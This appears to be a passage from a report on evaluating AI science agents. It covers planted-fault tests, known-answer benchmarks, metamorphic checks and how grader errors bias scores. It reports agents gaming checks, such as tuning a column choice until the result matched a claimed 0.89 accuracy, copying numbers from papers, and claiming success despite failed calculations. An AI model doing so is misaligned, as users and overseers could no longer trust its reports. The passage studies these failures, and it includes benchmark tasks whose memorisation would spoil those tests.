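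Comparing two systems takes many more runs. For example, a team needs about 390 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a new component cuts silent errors from 13% to 7%. Park and colleagues did 300 runs for each of four versions. With real simulations at twelve hours each, those runs would have taken up to 14,400 hours on a graphics processor. Precomputed output makes such comparisons practical, though it hides some errors. A team can then use a smaller number of full runs to look for errors that the gates miss.

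A limited budget is sometimes better spent on new tasks than on repeating the same ones. Zhang and colleagues ran three models five times on each of 20 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93 of its 100 runs, and five of its seven failures were on a single task. Only two tasks had mixed results, so its outcome depends mostly on the task, and new tasks would reveal more than further repeats. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 62 runs and had mixed results on 11 tasks, so its result from a single run of a task is often a matter of luck.

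Repeated runs of one task also don't count as independent evidence about other tasks. Shaked and Nagisetty ran every task three times in each mode, for 8,148 sessions in total. They averaged each task's three runs before calculating confidence intervals, so their sample was 97 tasks rather than 291 runs. They describe three as the smallest number that lets them report how much runs vary. Two runs would give a rough figure, though, and three runs of a task would still have about a two-in-three chance of missing a silent error that occurs 13% of the time.

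Repeated runs can't expose a mistake that an agent makes almost every time unless there is a reference to compare them with. Park and colleagues' agent made such a mistake with the com option when it had only the manual.

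## Tests with planted faults and known answers

A reference answer usually comes from someone else's calculation, and if that person made the same mistake as the agent, the grader passes a wrong answer. Evaluators can avoid this with tests whose correct response they know in advance. They can damage a file and see whether the agent objects, ask about a fact that a laboratory has already established, or run a calculation in two ways that must give matching results.

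### Damaged files, decoys and padded prompts

Fa and colleagues altered each of their ten biology tasks in three ways. They corrupted an input file, added an irrelevant decoy file, or put 800 to 1,900 words of needless background text before the prompt. They ran each version once, apparently with GPT-5.2 in Codex, and read the agent's messages and commands to see how it reacted.

The agent noticed the corruption in seven tasks, but six of those had the same crude fault. The team had replaced about 90% of the letters in the sequencing reads with N, which stands for an unknown letter, and set every quality score to the lowest value. In the seventh, every count in a table was 777. The agent missed a table of gene statistics filled with uninformative constants, 1,600 extra letters scattered through bacterial genomes, and a scrambled description of a family's members. Programs can read all three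 files without reporting an error. In the family task, the agent reached a wrong result even though the description contradicted the prompt. It had named the same mutation in all four runs on the undamaged files, so its consistent answers did not show that it checked its inputs.

Fa and colleagues think a human practitioner would readily distrust files like these. That seems too confident for the files with inserted letters. One inserted letter can garble the rest of a gene, but a person scrolling through millions of letters would see nothing odd.

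The agent often continued after noticing the damage. In three tasks, it remarked on the corruption and then tried to work around it with another analysis or downloaded reference data. In a fourth, it carried on until a program failed. A substitute can be reasonable if the agent tells the user, but it can also change the question being answered. One task asks for mutations that two bacterial lines acquired after splitting from an ancestor, and the team had corrupted the ancestor's reads. An agent that used a public genome instead would also list mutations that the ancestor already had.

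The agent used the decoy in two of the ten tasks. In one, it had to compare four genomes of the bacterium *Micrococcus* and keep the gene clusters present in all of them. It collected every file with the right extension, including a planted genome of *E. coli*, a distant relative. Any cluster missing from *E. coli* would drop out of the answer, and the shorter list would look normal. In the other, it searched a database of viruses although the task was about bacteria.

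The padded prompts lowered the share of steps that the agent completed by 28 percentage points on average, but this average is fragile. Three tasks fell by 100 points, three didn't change, and one rose by 75, which the irrelevant text can hardly have caused. In the three that fell, the agent kept restating the task and then stopped without producing much. A user would notice that at once, so padding mostly caused obvious failures.

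### Noticing, diagnosing and acting

A yes-or-no score for detecting a fault does not distinguish an agent that then stops from one that carries on. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives partial credit. It tests eight models on 203 life-science tasks built on real public data. In 79 of these tasks, the agent checks whether a dataset is fit for analysis. The agent gets no credit for missing a planted defect, some for noticing it, more for diagnosing it correctly, and full credit for also taking the right action.

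In one task, the planted defect is a unit error. The data give each gene's activity in transcripts per million, so the values for a sample should add up to about a million. The team changed the scale by a factor of 100, which an agent can notice by adding up a sample's column. The agent should then conclude that the scale is wrong, rescale the affected columns, and leave the raw counts alone. An agent that discards the sample instead has noticed the problem but lost usable data.

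Another 102 tasks require an analysis, and in 34 of these the data are sound but the obvious procedure gives an invalid result. For example, the chemical mark H3K27me3 covers long stretches of DNA, but MACS3 looks for narrow peaks by default. It finishes normally and returns a full list of peaks, but the list splits the long stretches into fragments and underestimates how much DNA carries the mark.

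In the analysis tasks, the models fully recognised the planted problem in 425 of 624 attempts (68%). In 126 of those 425 attempts (30%), they earned only half the credit for reflecting the problem in their conclusions. This share ranged from 19% for Claude Opus 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In these cases, a user who reads only the conclusion is not much better off than if the agent had noticed nothing.

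### Why the test needs sound data

If every file in a test is faulty, an agent that objects to everything gets a perfect detection score. Huang and colleagues therefore included eight sound datasets among the 79 data checks. Seven more contain something real that resembles a defect. In one, a blood sample differs from the others because the patient had severe COVID-19, and the agent should keep it.

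Two rates describe how well an agent separates the two kinds of data:

detection rate = faulty inputs it objects to ÷ all faulty inputs

false-alarm rate = sound inputs it objects to ÷ all sound inputs

Suppose a test has 20 faulty and 80 sound datasets.

| Agent | Objections to faulty data | Objections to sound data | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 20 | 80 | 100% | 100% |
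| Objects to nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Checks the data | 16 | 8 | 80% | 10% |

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives 70 points for the third agent and zero for the first two, although the first looks best on the faulty data alone. An agent that objects at random also gets about zero.

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common faults are. If 50 of a laboratory's 1,000 datasets are faulty, the third agent raises 40 justified alarms and 95 false ones. Only 30% of its alarms are justified, and its users may soon stop reading them. If the false-alarm rate were cut to 2%, there would be 19 false alarms, and about two in three alarms would be justified.

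The models in *DISCERN* raised far more false alarms than that, correctly accepting sound data in only 19 of 64 attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on planted defects, 91 out of 100, but accepted only one of eight sound datasets, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. Astra still had the best average on the data checks because sound datasets make up only a tenth of them. Including sound data helps only if readers see the results for sound and defective data separately.

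The 30% acceptance rate probably makes the models look more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. Their task was to check data, so they may have expected to find something, and real public datasets have blemishes. The models also earned about half of the available credit on the sound datasets, which suggests that many of their objections were mild. It can also be hard to distinguish a defect from a need for routine preparation. Protein structures from X-ray experiments normally lack hydrogen atoms. One task counts this as a planted problem that the agent must handle, but under the grading notes for the sound version of the structure, the agent should not flag it. The gap between Astra and Opus is also uncertain, since two equally cautious models would differ this much on eight datasets about one time in eight.

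Fa and colleagues didn't report how often their agent objected to undamaged files, so readers can't tell how much of its seven-in-ten detection rate came from a general habit of raising concerns.

### Answers fixed before the test

An evaluator can also test the result directly if she knows the answer without relying on an analysis of the data. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions of this kind. Experts chose real datasets and asked about properties that an experimenter controlled or a separate test had confirmed. One question is which gene the experimenters had switched off in a set of samples. Another is which virus had infected a patient. The agent gets the patient's RNA, and a PCR test had already identified the virus. The agent may use any method, and the grader looks only at the answer.

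Each author also had to submit a notebook showing that the data contain the signal. Up to five experts then tried each question without help. For 76 questions, at least one expert succeeded, and none solved the other 23. Anthropic had removed four more questions as broken. It can't rule out that some of the 23 are impossible, because a notebook written by someone who knows the answer doesn't prove that anyone could find it from scratch.

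In April 2026, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 30% of the 23 hard questions, averaged over five attempts at each. Anthropic also had that model analyse how consistently its predecessors succeeded. Among the questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% of the easier ones in at least four of the five attempts, but only 44% of the hard ones. It solved another 44% of the hard ones only once or twice, and some of these successes may be lucky guesses. If a question has ten plausible answers, an agent that picks one at random has a 41% chance of being right at least once in five attempts.

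Questions like these can be graded without trusting another scientist's analysis, though a laboratory can still mislabel a sample. A correct answer is weak evidence of a sound method, since an agent can recognise a familiar dataset or identify the right organ by poor reasoning. Most of the answers are also names, such as a gene or a species, so these questions can miss the many silent errors that change the size of a number.

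Simulated data can provide tests with known numerical answers. In one of Fa and colleagues' tasks, a program generated the sequencing reads, so the true count for every transcript is known. An evaluator could likewise generate artificial ion paths for the lithium calculation. In each interval Δt, she moves every ion along each axis by a random distance with variance 2DΔt. For a diffusion coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁶ square centimetres per second and snapshots 0.1 picoseconds apart, the variance is 0.004 square ångströms. If she generates enough ions to make the scatter small, an agent that divides the slope of mean squared displacement against time by four instead of six will report 3 × 10⁻⁶, and she will know that it is wrong. This tests only the analysis, because the forces on the ions are not simulated.

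### Shuffled labels

A negative control is a test in which the effect should be absent. Suppose an agent compares gene activity in six treated and six untreated mice and reports 900 significant genes. The evaluator can shuffle the labels so that each new group contains three treated and three untreated mice, then rerun the agent's script. The treatment can no longer explain a difference between the groups, so with the usual correction for the number of genes and a 5% threshold, a sound analysis should find no significant genes in about 19 of 20 shuffles. If hundreds still appear, the script is producing false positives.

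An agent may treat cells from the same animal as independent measurements, so that an experiment with a thousand cells from each of 12 mice appears to have 12,000 samples. Ordinary differences between mice then look highly significant, however the mice are grouped. *DISCERN* includes a task of this kind, in which the two groups don't differ biologically and the agent has to combine each donor's cells before comparing the groups. To detect the error, an evaluator must shuffle the group labels of whole mice. If she shuffles the labels of single cells, both groups contain cells from every mouse, the differences between mice cancel out, and the faulty script passes.

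Laboratories also build negative controls into experiments. In a CRISPR screen, researchers use short guide sequences to disable thousands of genes, one per cell, and see which cells die out. Some guides target jellyfish, bacterial or firefly genes that human cells don't have, so these guides should do nothing. In another of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the cells with these guides die out anyway, and the agent should stop using the guides as a neutral baseline.

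With three mice per group, no shuffle can balance the treated and untreated animals, so some of the real effect remains. A script that reversed the direction of every change would pass the shuffling test, as would one that never finds anything. To catch a script that never finds anything, the evaluator can plant an effect. If she picks 200 genes and deletes each of their reads with a 50% chance in one shuffled group, the script should find most of the 200 and report that their activity has halved.

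### Results that must agree

Software testers check a program against an answer they call an oracle, but much scientific software has none. According to *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022), modellers instead use a second program, an exact solution for a simple case, experimental results or expert judgement. They have also turned to metamorphic testing, a method introduced in *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a reissue of a 1998 report. The tester takes a run that appears to have succeeded and derives further runs from it. The tester needs to know only how the results should be related, not the right result of any single run.

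*Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) writes such a relation as

f(g(X)) = h(f(X)),

where X is the input, f the program, g a change to the input, and h the change that should follow in the result. For an agent, f should include its settings and analysis script as well as the scientific program, because those are the parts in doubt. The evaluator should rerun the script and not the agent, which might write a different script the second time.

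| Change to the input | What the result should do | Error that the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Give the atoms' positions in another unit | Keep the same energy | A length in the wrong unit |
| Shift every atom of a crystal in VASP by the same distance | Keep the same energy | A grid that is too coarse |
| Rename the group "untreated" to "control" | Keep the direction of every gene's change | A baseline that R chose by the alphabet |
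| Reorder the sequences in a BLAST database | Keep the same best hit | A limit that ends the search too early |

**A unit check without a reference answer.** In the earlier hydrogen molecule example, a paper gives a distance of 1.4 bohr and the agent mistakenly enters it in PySCF as 1.4 ångströms. The evaluator converts the paper's value to ångströms (1.4 × 0.529 = 0.741) and uses it in a second input. Both inputs should describe the same molecule, so the energies should match.

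Part of the energy is the repulsion between the two nuclei, which in hartrees is 1/R for a distance of R bohr. The second input gives 1/1.4 = 0.714. The agent's 1.4 ångströms are 2.646 bohr, which gives 1/2.646 = 0.378. The difference of 0.336 hartrees, about 211 kilocalories per mole, is far more than rounding could cause, so the evaluator could tell that one of the inputs must be wrong without knowing the true energy of hydrogen.

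The test misses a unit error if the second input is derived from the first. An agent that wrongly reads the paper's 1.4 as ångströms will convert it to 2.646 bohr, and the two runs will agree on the energy of the wrong molecule. The evaluator therefore has to write the second input from the original request.

**Conservation of energy.** When a simulation has no thermostat and a fixed volume, its total energy should stay constant. For a single vibrating bond with period P, the standard integration method makes the energy swing by a fraction

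(πΔt / P)²

of its maximum. A bond to hydrogen has a period of about 9.5 femtoseconds, so the swing is 11% at a time step of 1 femtosecond, 44% at 2 and 98% at 3. In a liquid, the swings of many bonds partly cancel, but halving the step should still cut the fluctuation to about a quarter. The agent has to switch the thermostat off for this test, because a thermostat adds and removes energy. The test can't expose a time step that is far too short.

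Some tests check that the calculations within a single study agree with each other. *Cloudra* (Yang, Zhou and Li, 2026) describes a system of agents that works out how chemical reactions proceed. For each step of a reaction, the system looks for the saddle point between the starting material and the product, calculates the vibrations there, and follows the energy downhill in both directions. The program checks that all these calculations use the same saddle point and that the two paths end at the molecules the agent named. Without these checks, an agent may accept a valid saddle point that belongs to a different reaction.

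The system earned full marks for self-consistency on 24 of 40 benchmark tasks, compared with seven for a baseline using the same model. The team designed both the system and the benchmark around these relations, which put the baseline at a disadvantage. The benchmark's other ten tasks concern the limits of the permitted methods.

### Where these checks fail

Two wrong results can still satisfy the relation being tested. Shifting the crystal, converting the units or refining the grid would not reveal a missing van der Waals correction, and the methane balance held in Chiang and He's graphene model even though the model was faulty. Finding such errors requires comparing the results with something outside the model, such as a measurement or a more accurate method.

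Random variation also complicates the tests. Two LAMMPS runs with correctly converted units start out identical, but rounding differences grow until the atoms follow different paths. The evaluator can compare the atoms' positions only early in the runs. After that, she has to compare averages and allow for their scatter, which can hide a small error.

Good relations are also hard to find. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) notes that thorough testing takes many relations, that finding them takes experienced experts, and that a failed test doesn't show where the fault is. According to *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software*, automatic methods for finding relations exist for only a few kinds of software. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review, calls metamorphic testing promising but notes that long running times make it hard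 to run many tests. The lithium calculation takes about twelve hours, so an evaluator would probably limit the repeated runs to a few hundred steps or rerun only the analysis on a saved simulation. Either would catch a wrong unit or divisor, but neither would catch a liquid that never reached equilibrium.

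## How undetected errors raise or lower a score

None of these checks catches every error, and some reject correct work. False acceptances raise an agent's benchmark score, and false rejections lower it. Which effect is larger depends on how good the agent is.

### The size of the bias

Let c be the share of an agent's runs whose work is right, counting benign errors as right. Let a be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong runs that the grader passes, and r the false rejection rate, the share of right runs that it fails. The grader then passes c(1 − r) of all runs correctly and (1 − c)a by mistake, so the score is

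s = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a,

and the bias is

s − c = (1 − c)a − cr.

Grading errors change an agent's score by (1 − c)a − cr, where c is the share of runs that are right, a is the share of wrong runs the grader passes, and r is the share of right runs it fails. The score is too high when c is below a/(a + r) and too low when c is above it. The same grader therefore tends to overrate weak agents, which have more wrong runs to pass, and underrate strong ones, which have more right runs to fail.

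The table shows the scores that three graders would give to three agents.

| Runs that are right | Even grader (a = 10%, r = 10%) | Lenient grader (a = 30%, r = 10%) | Strict grader (a = 2%, r = 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 42% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 44% |
| 90% | 82% | 84% | 77% |

The even grader adds six points to the weakest agent's score and takes eight from the strongest's. The real gap between them is 70 points, but the scores differ by only 56. Rewriting the score as

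s = a + (1 − a − r)c

shows why. The grader shrinks every difference between two agents by the factor 1 − a − r, which is 0.8 for the even grader and 0.6 for the lenient one. It shrinks an agent's progress in the same way, so an improvement of ten points looks like eight, or six.

These examples assume that a and r are the same for every agent, which often isn't true. Suppose one agent is right in 65% of runs and crashes in the rest, so the grader never passes its wrong runs. Another is right in 55% of runs but always delivers a plausible number, and the grader accepts half of its wrong ones. The first agent scores 65% and the second 77.5%, so the less accurate agent ranks higher, even though its errors are harder for a user to notice.

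### The lithium runs again

The bias can be much larger than in these examples. Of the 30 full runs by the single agent that Park and colleagues tested, 17 were right, 12 had silent errors and one had a loud error. A grader that checked only whether the run finished with a plausible value would have passed 29 of the 30, giving a score of 97% to an agent that was right 57% of the time. In the notation above, a is 12/13, or 92%, and r is zero.

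The same grader would have passed all 30 runs of the team's multi-agent system, including the four with silent errors. The experts passed 87% of that system's runs and 57% of the single agent's. The lenient grader would have passed 100% and 97%, and a reader would have concluded that the two systems were about equally good.

A lenient grader can hide much of an improvement. The two reviewing models raised the pass rate at the last stage by 14.8 points. They also reduced the share of results that were wrong but within a factor of two of the reference, by 10.3 points. A grader that accepted every value in that range would have measured a gain of 14.8 − 10.3 = 4.5 points.

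### Why graders pass wrong work

A wide tolerance is the simplest reason a wrong result passes, and a tolerance can be wider than it looks. In the polyethylene task from Kumar and colleagues' benchmark, the agent reports the average potential energy per atom. This is roughly −4 eV, so a 5% tolerance allows an error of about 0.2 eV. Nearly all of the energy comes from the chemical bonds. The weak attraction between neighbouring chains, which the task also requires, contributes perhaps a few hundredths of an electronvolt per atom. An agent that left it out would probably pass, as would one that started the simulation at 600 K instead of 300 K, which changes the energy by about 0.02 eV. A 5% tolerance on the attraction energy alone would expose the omission.

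Errors that cancel each other, like the com option and the overheated thermostat described earlier, get past even a narrow tolerance.

An agent may also have memorized the answer. The density of a common liquid, for example, is in textbooks, and a grader that checks only the number can't distinguish a calculated value from a remembered one. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by excluding studies made public before August 2025 and cutting the agents off from the internet. They found no clear link between a study's publication date and how often agents passed its tasks, which suggests that memory contributed little.

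Other benchmarks have to give the agent the answer. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 claims from ten papers. The agent gets the claim, the paper and sometimes the original code or data, and has up to 72 hours to produce evidence for or against the claim. A second model then reads the agent's files, compares them with a hidden procedure written by an expert, and gives a score from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 counts as a success. Most claims centre on a number, so the agent usually knows what its result is supposed to be.

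In one task, an agent had to check the claim that a neural network predicts which phases an alloy forms, with an accuracy of about 0.89 for temperatures between 1,250 and 1,450. This required selecting the test samples in that range. The temperature was in the last input column, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The agent instead searched the columns for one that looked like a temperature, picked column 18, tried several ranges and kept the combination whose accuracy, 0.8894, came closest to the claim.

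This run passed with an overall score of 4 even though the judge had detected the flaw. The judge gave it 2 out of 5 for scientific rigour but full marks for the accuracy of the result. Huang and colleagues present the case as a subtle failure. The agent showed only that the network reaches 0.89 on some subset of the samples, which is much weaker than the claim.

Circular reasoning here covers copying numbers from the paper into the code and tuning parameters until the result matches. The judge found it in 19 of 85 runs by Claude Code with Kimi K2.5, and in four to eight runs by each of the other four agents. The judge's labels agreed only moderately with those of human experts, so these counts are approximate. A grader that compared only the final number would pass many such runs.

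Trusting the agent's own verdict would be even riskier. The judge labelled 6 to 18 of each agent's 85 runs overconfident, for example because the agent claimed success in its final report despite large numerical errors or a failed calculation.

### When the reference shares the agent's defaults

The last cause of false acceptance is an error in the reference answer. If the curators and the agent both left a setting at the same unsuitable default, their results agree and the grader passes the agent.

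An undetected error could raise a model's score in *INCARBench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which asks language models to write INCAR, the VASP settings file, for 48 materials and four types of calculation each. The reference files come from the Materials Project, a public database of VASP calculations. Where a file omits a setting that has a documented default, the benchmark fills in the default before comparing. A setting that both the reference file and the model's file omit therefore counts as a match, whether or not the default suits the material.

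The benchmark seems to catch the most familiar error, leaving out van der Waals corrections. It lists these corrections among the settings that can invalidate a calculation, and models scored lower on layered materials, where the corrections matter, so the references evidently include them in such cases. Errors are more likely to go undetected in settings that nobody thought to add to the database's recipe. Shao and colleagues call the reference a standardised target and not the only correct answer, and they ran no calculations, so it is unknown how often a setting that matches the reference is a poor one.

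A flawed reference can also cause a better answer to fail. Suppose the database's calculation of nickel oxide started with all the magnetic moments parallel, although in the real material they alternate from layer to layer. INCARBench requires the starting moments to match the reference exactly, so a model that copied the parallel arrangement would pass and one that set the alternating arrangement would fail.

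If a grader's reference answer is wrong in 5% of tasks and the grader is otherwise perfect, then on those tasks it fails every correct run and passes any run that repeats the reference's mistake. An agent that is always right would score 95%. If half of the wrong runs on those tasks repeat the mistake, an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 20% of the time scores 21%. Wrong references therefore distort the scores of strong agents the most.

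Partial credit can also give wrong work a high score. INCARBench's overall score averages the share of correct settings among those that define the physics and the share among numerical settings. If a file has ten of each and one magnetism setting is wrong, it scores 95%, although the calculation may be worthless. Shao and colleagues therefore also report how often a model gets every critical group of settings right in the same file. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score, 84.7%, but nearly all models score substantially lower on this second measure, which is closer to what a user needs to know.

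### Why graders fail right work

Many scientific choices have more than one sound answer. For example, AutoMat's definition of a methodological deviation includes using the projector augmented-wave method where the paper used ultrasoft pseudopotentials. Both are common ways to approximate an atom's inner electrons, and they often give nearly the same result, so a judge that marked an agent down for the choice alone could fail good work.

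Rules about how to write a setting can do the same. *INCARBench* fills in defaults, so a model loses nothing by omitting a setting whose default is right. *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models for Reliable VASP INCAR Generation* (2026), which tested small models on the same benchmark, describes a stricter score that gives zero for any critical setting the file doesn't state. The stricter rule is defensible because somebody can check a choice that is written in the file, but it fails input files that would produce exactly the right calculation.

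A very high score limits how many correct answers a grader can have rejected. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92 of Zhang and colleagues' 94 tasks, so the grading rules can have wrongly rejected at most two of its answers. The rules might still reject sound methods that Astra didn't use, or pass mistakes that it shared with the reference.

**Methods that papers leave out.** When a paper doesn't state a setting, the agent has to choose one, and a sensible choice can still lead to a different number. According to the materials scientists who worked on AutoMat, papers that use density functional theory don't usually list every parameter or include the input files, because researchers expect readers to know the standard values. Agents did worst when they had to rebuild the method from the paper's text. Their average scores ranged from 1.5 to 3.0 out of 5, and only Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had a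 success rate much above zero. Success rates were between 37% and 71% when agents had essential code, models or data from the original study.

Some of these failures probably reflect missing information. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read the papers and files without running anything. It identified the expected result for 73 of the 85 claims. For 28 claims, it understood the claim but couldn't specify the method or parameters, and the paper often didn't state the details it missed.

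Other failures were the agent's own fault. One agent correctly noticed that the input files it needed were missing, downloaded some other files, and gave up after 8 minutes and 40 seconds. Huang and colleagues interpret a failure as showing that the agent didn't recover the intended procedure from the public material. That is fair, but a failure doesn't show that the agent's science was bad, and a reader who sees only the success rate may assume it does.

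Even specialists can't always reproduce published results. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the studies behind their tasks, their results sometimes differed from the published values, mostly because the papers had left out some inputs. Their own work might have failed if graded against the published values, so they used their own results as references and wrote the tasks to match.

**Noise in the reference.** The earlier estimate that a 5% tolerance fails about a third of correct runs that scatter by 5% assumed an exact reference. If the reference comes from a single run, it scatters too. The standard deviation of the difference between two independent runs is

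√(σ² + σ²) = 1.41σ,

or 7.1% when σ is 5%, and a 5% tolerance then fails 48% of correct runs. Averaging ten runs for the reference brings this back down to 34%. If σ is 2%, the tolerance fails 8% of correct runs with a single reference run and 1% with an exact reference. Repeating the agent's run doesn't solve the problem, because every repeat faces the same reference, which may be too high or too low.

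A task's time limit can favour less careful work. The polyethylene task allows 3,450 seconds, and the curators' own simulation took 1,050. An agent might check its time step by running the simulation again with half the step, which takes twice as long. The two runs together take 3,150 seconds and leave 300 for reading the task, writing the scripts and analysing the output. An agent that skips the check has 2,400 seconds for the same work.

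Failing a run that times out is correct if the score is meant to measure what the agent delivers within the limit, but it is a false rejection if the score is meant to measure what the agent could do with enough time. In Zhang and colleagues' workflows, 11 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 26 failed runs had reached the five-hour limit, so its score differs considerably between the two measures.

### The test with human experts

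Kumar and colleagues measured how often competent people would fail their benchmark. Each of five experts simulated ten systems, five in GROMACS and five in LAMMPS, spread evenly over the three levels of difficulty. The experts had the files that describe the atoms and their bonds, and reported 95 quantities in all, 87 of them within 5% of the reference.

Each of the other eight could be a right answer that the tolerance rejected or a mistake by an expert. If all eight were right, the false rejection rate is 8/95, or 8.4%. If three were mistakes, it is 5/92, or 5.4%. So 8.4% is an upper bound for these experts and these files.

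This estimate is rough, partly because the sample is small. Eight misses in 95 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%. It is also a rate per quantity, but an agent solves a task only if all its quantities pass. The experts' systems averaged 1.9 quantities each, so if the misses were independent, about 15% of the systems would have at least one.

Unlike the experts, agents sometimes have to build the structure file themselves, which gives them more chances to make reasonable choices that differ from the curators'. The test also compared only values, so it left out cases where an agent had the right answer but ran out of time or wrote a file that the grader couldn't read.

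Even so, the bound shows that false rejection can't explain the agents' low scores. Claude Code and Codex each scored 21% on the easy tasks. If the grader had wrongly failed 15% of their correct solutions and passed no wrong ones, their true success rate would be 0.21/0.85, or 25%. On the hard tasks, 4% would become 5%. False rejection lowers the score much more for an agent that is nearly always right. If its true success rate were 95%, the same grader would lower its score by 14 points.

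### Estimating the two rates by hand

A benchmark can measure a and r if experts check a sample of its runs without seeing the grader's verdicts. Solving the formula for the score then gives an estimate of the true share,

c = (s − a) / (1 − a − r).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In AutoMat, experts scored 40 runs, chosen to cover the different agents and types of task. They considered 15 successful, and the judge failed two of those. The judge passed none of the 25 runs that the experts failed. This gives r = 2/15, or 13%, and a = 0.

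| Agent | Judge's success rate | Corrected, a = 0 | Corrected, a = 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% | 61% | 55% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 23% | 27% | 16% |

The last column is there because the judge could have a false acceptance rate as high as about 11%, even though it accepted none of the 25 wrong runs. At that rate, its score for Codex would be seven points too high instead of four points too low, so the sample can't settle the direction of the bias for the weaker agent. The false rejection rate, measured at two out of 15, could be anywhere from 4% to 38%, and at 38% Claude Code would have been right 85% of the time.

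The judge's two error rates also depend on the pass mark, so a team that changes the mark has to recalculate both. If a 3 had counted as a success, the judge would have failed six of the 31 runs that the experts passed (19%) and passed one of the nine that the experts failed (11%).

The correction also assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct. In AutoMat, the expert who scored a run had written the study it tried to reproduce. Huang and colleagues found that materials scientists tended to be generous with partial reproductions, because they know how hard the work is, while the judge applied the written criteria more strictly. If the experts were too generous about the two disputed runs, the judge was right to fail those runs and the score needs no correction for false rejection.

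Instead of checking runs at random, a team can sample passes and failures separately. This is useful when one of the two is rare. Let u be the share of checked passes that turn out to be wrong and v the share of checked failures that turn out to be right. Then

c = s(1 − u) + (1 − s)v.

Suppose an agent passes 600 of 1,000 runs, and experts check 40 passes and 40 failures. They find that six of the passes are wrong and four of the failures are right, so u is 15% and v is 10%. The corrected share is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.55, five points below the score. The two rates follow from the same numbers:

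a = su / (1 − c) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 20%

r = (1 − s)v / c = 0.04 / 0.55 = 7%

With 80 checks, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected share runs from about 47% to 63%, so the true share could still be above the original score of 60%. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many checks.

Reviewers need to sample both failed and passed runs. Zhang and colleagues found their faulty rules by analysing failed runs, as a team naturally does when it wants to know why a good agent failed. But this search finds only false rejections, and fixing them can only raise scores. It misses wrong runs that passed. Kumar and colleagues looked for one kind of false acceptance, answers that the agent had guessed, but a real simulation with a wrong setting would not look like a guess.

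The checkers also have to look at more than the answer, because if they compare it with the reference the grader used, they will repeat any mistakes in that reference. They need to read the scripts and settings, as Park and colleagues' experts did, and rerun the calculation with different settings where the reference is in doubt.

The sample has to cover each agent whose score the team wants to correct. If a team measures *a* on an agent that mostly crashes and applies it to one that mostly makes silent errors, the corrected score will still be too high.

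## What guidance recovers, and what a score should count

Checking a sample of runs by hand can correct a score for the grader's mistakes, but the corrected figure still describes only one combination of harness, prompt and documents. Park and colleagues' agent wrote a correct LAMMPS script for lithium diffusion 1% of the time with the manual alone, and 66% of the time after a larger model had annotated the manual. Both figures are right, and the bias formula doesn't show which better describes the agent's ability, because it corrects only for grading errors.

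### The argument from latent ability

Latent ability is what a model can do when it has suitable tools, documents and instructions. Someone who thinks that a low score understates it can argue like this:

1. The model has the scientific knowledge that the task requires.
2. It failed because of a convention that the documentation doesn't state.
3. A short instruction removes the failure.
4. Therefore the test understated the model's latent ability.

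The argument works well for one error that Zhang and colleagues found in their materials science benchmark. Four of their ten agents followed the manual's example and gave LAMMPS two element names for a two-layer material that needed six. Knowing the physics of the layers doesn't help with this naming rule. One sentence of guidance would probably have fixed the mistake, though nobody tested that. Running the program seems to have much the same effect. When seven models had to run their own software in long workflows, misusing it caused only three of their 102 failures.

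The same agents also left out the van der Waals correction for the same material. The models could probably have explained, if asked, that the weak van der Waals attraction holds the layers together. An instruction to switch on the correction would remove the failure, but it would also make the physical decision that the task was testing. The argument therefore also needs to assume that the instruction doesn't supply the judgement under test, and instructions differ a lot in how much of that judgement they supply.

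| Instruction | What it supplies | What a pass then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Run the script briefly before submitting it | A habit that suits any task | The agent can repair errors that the program reports |
| Give one element name for each atom type | A convention of the software | The agent can do the rest of the set-up |
| Consider which forces hold the material together | A hint about where to look | The agent can choose a method when reminded |
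| Switch on a van der Waals correction | The physical choice | The agent can find and set an option |

### Documentation for an astrophysics agent

Rawat and Flek measured how much documentation helps CMBAgent, another team's open-source astrophysics agent, use the program CAMB. They gave 14 tasks to three systems, ten times each. A run's score is its mark for the input parameters multiplied by its mark for the calculated curve, or zero if the run produces no valid output.

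| System | Runs with valid output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, a single reply without tools | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with the documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

Only the step from 0.15 to 0.85 isolates the effect of the documentation. The earlier step added a harness that let the agent run its code and gave it up to 50 rounds to get it right. The harness prevented many crashes. However, about 47% of the harness runs without documentation had acceptable parameters but a wrong curve.

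These results don't support the premise that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. Without documentation, CMBAgent did well on only one task, scoring 0.63, and Rawat and Flek think the required command is common enough for the model to have known it. On the other tasks, much of the gain came from information the model lacked.

Two tasks stayed near zero even with the documentation, because it didn't say which units or final processing the answer needed. In one, most runs left out an option called *raw_cl*. CAMB then multiplies the strength of the signal at each angular scale ℓ by

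ℓ(ℓ + 1) / 2π,

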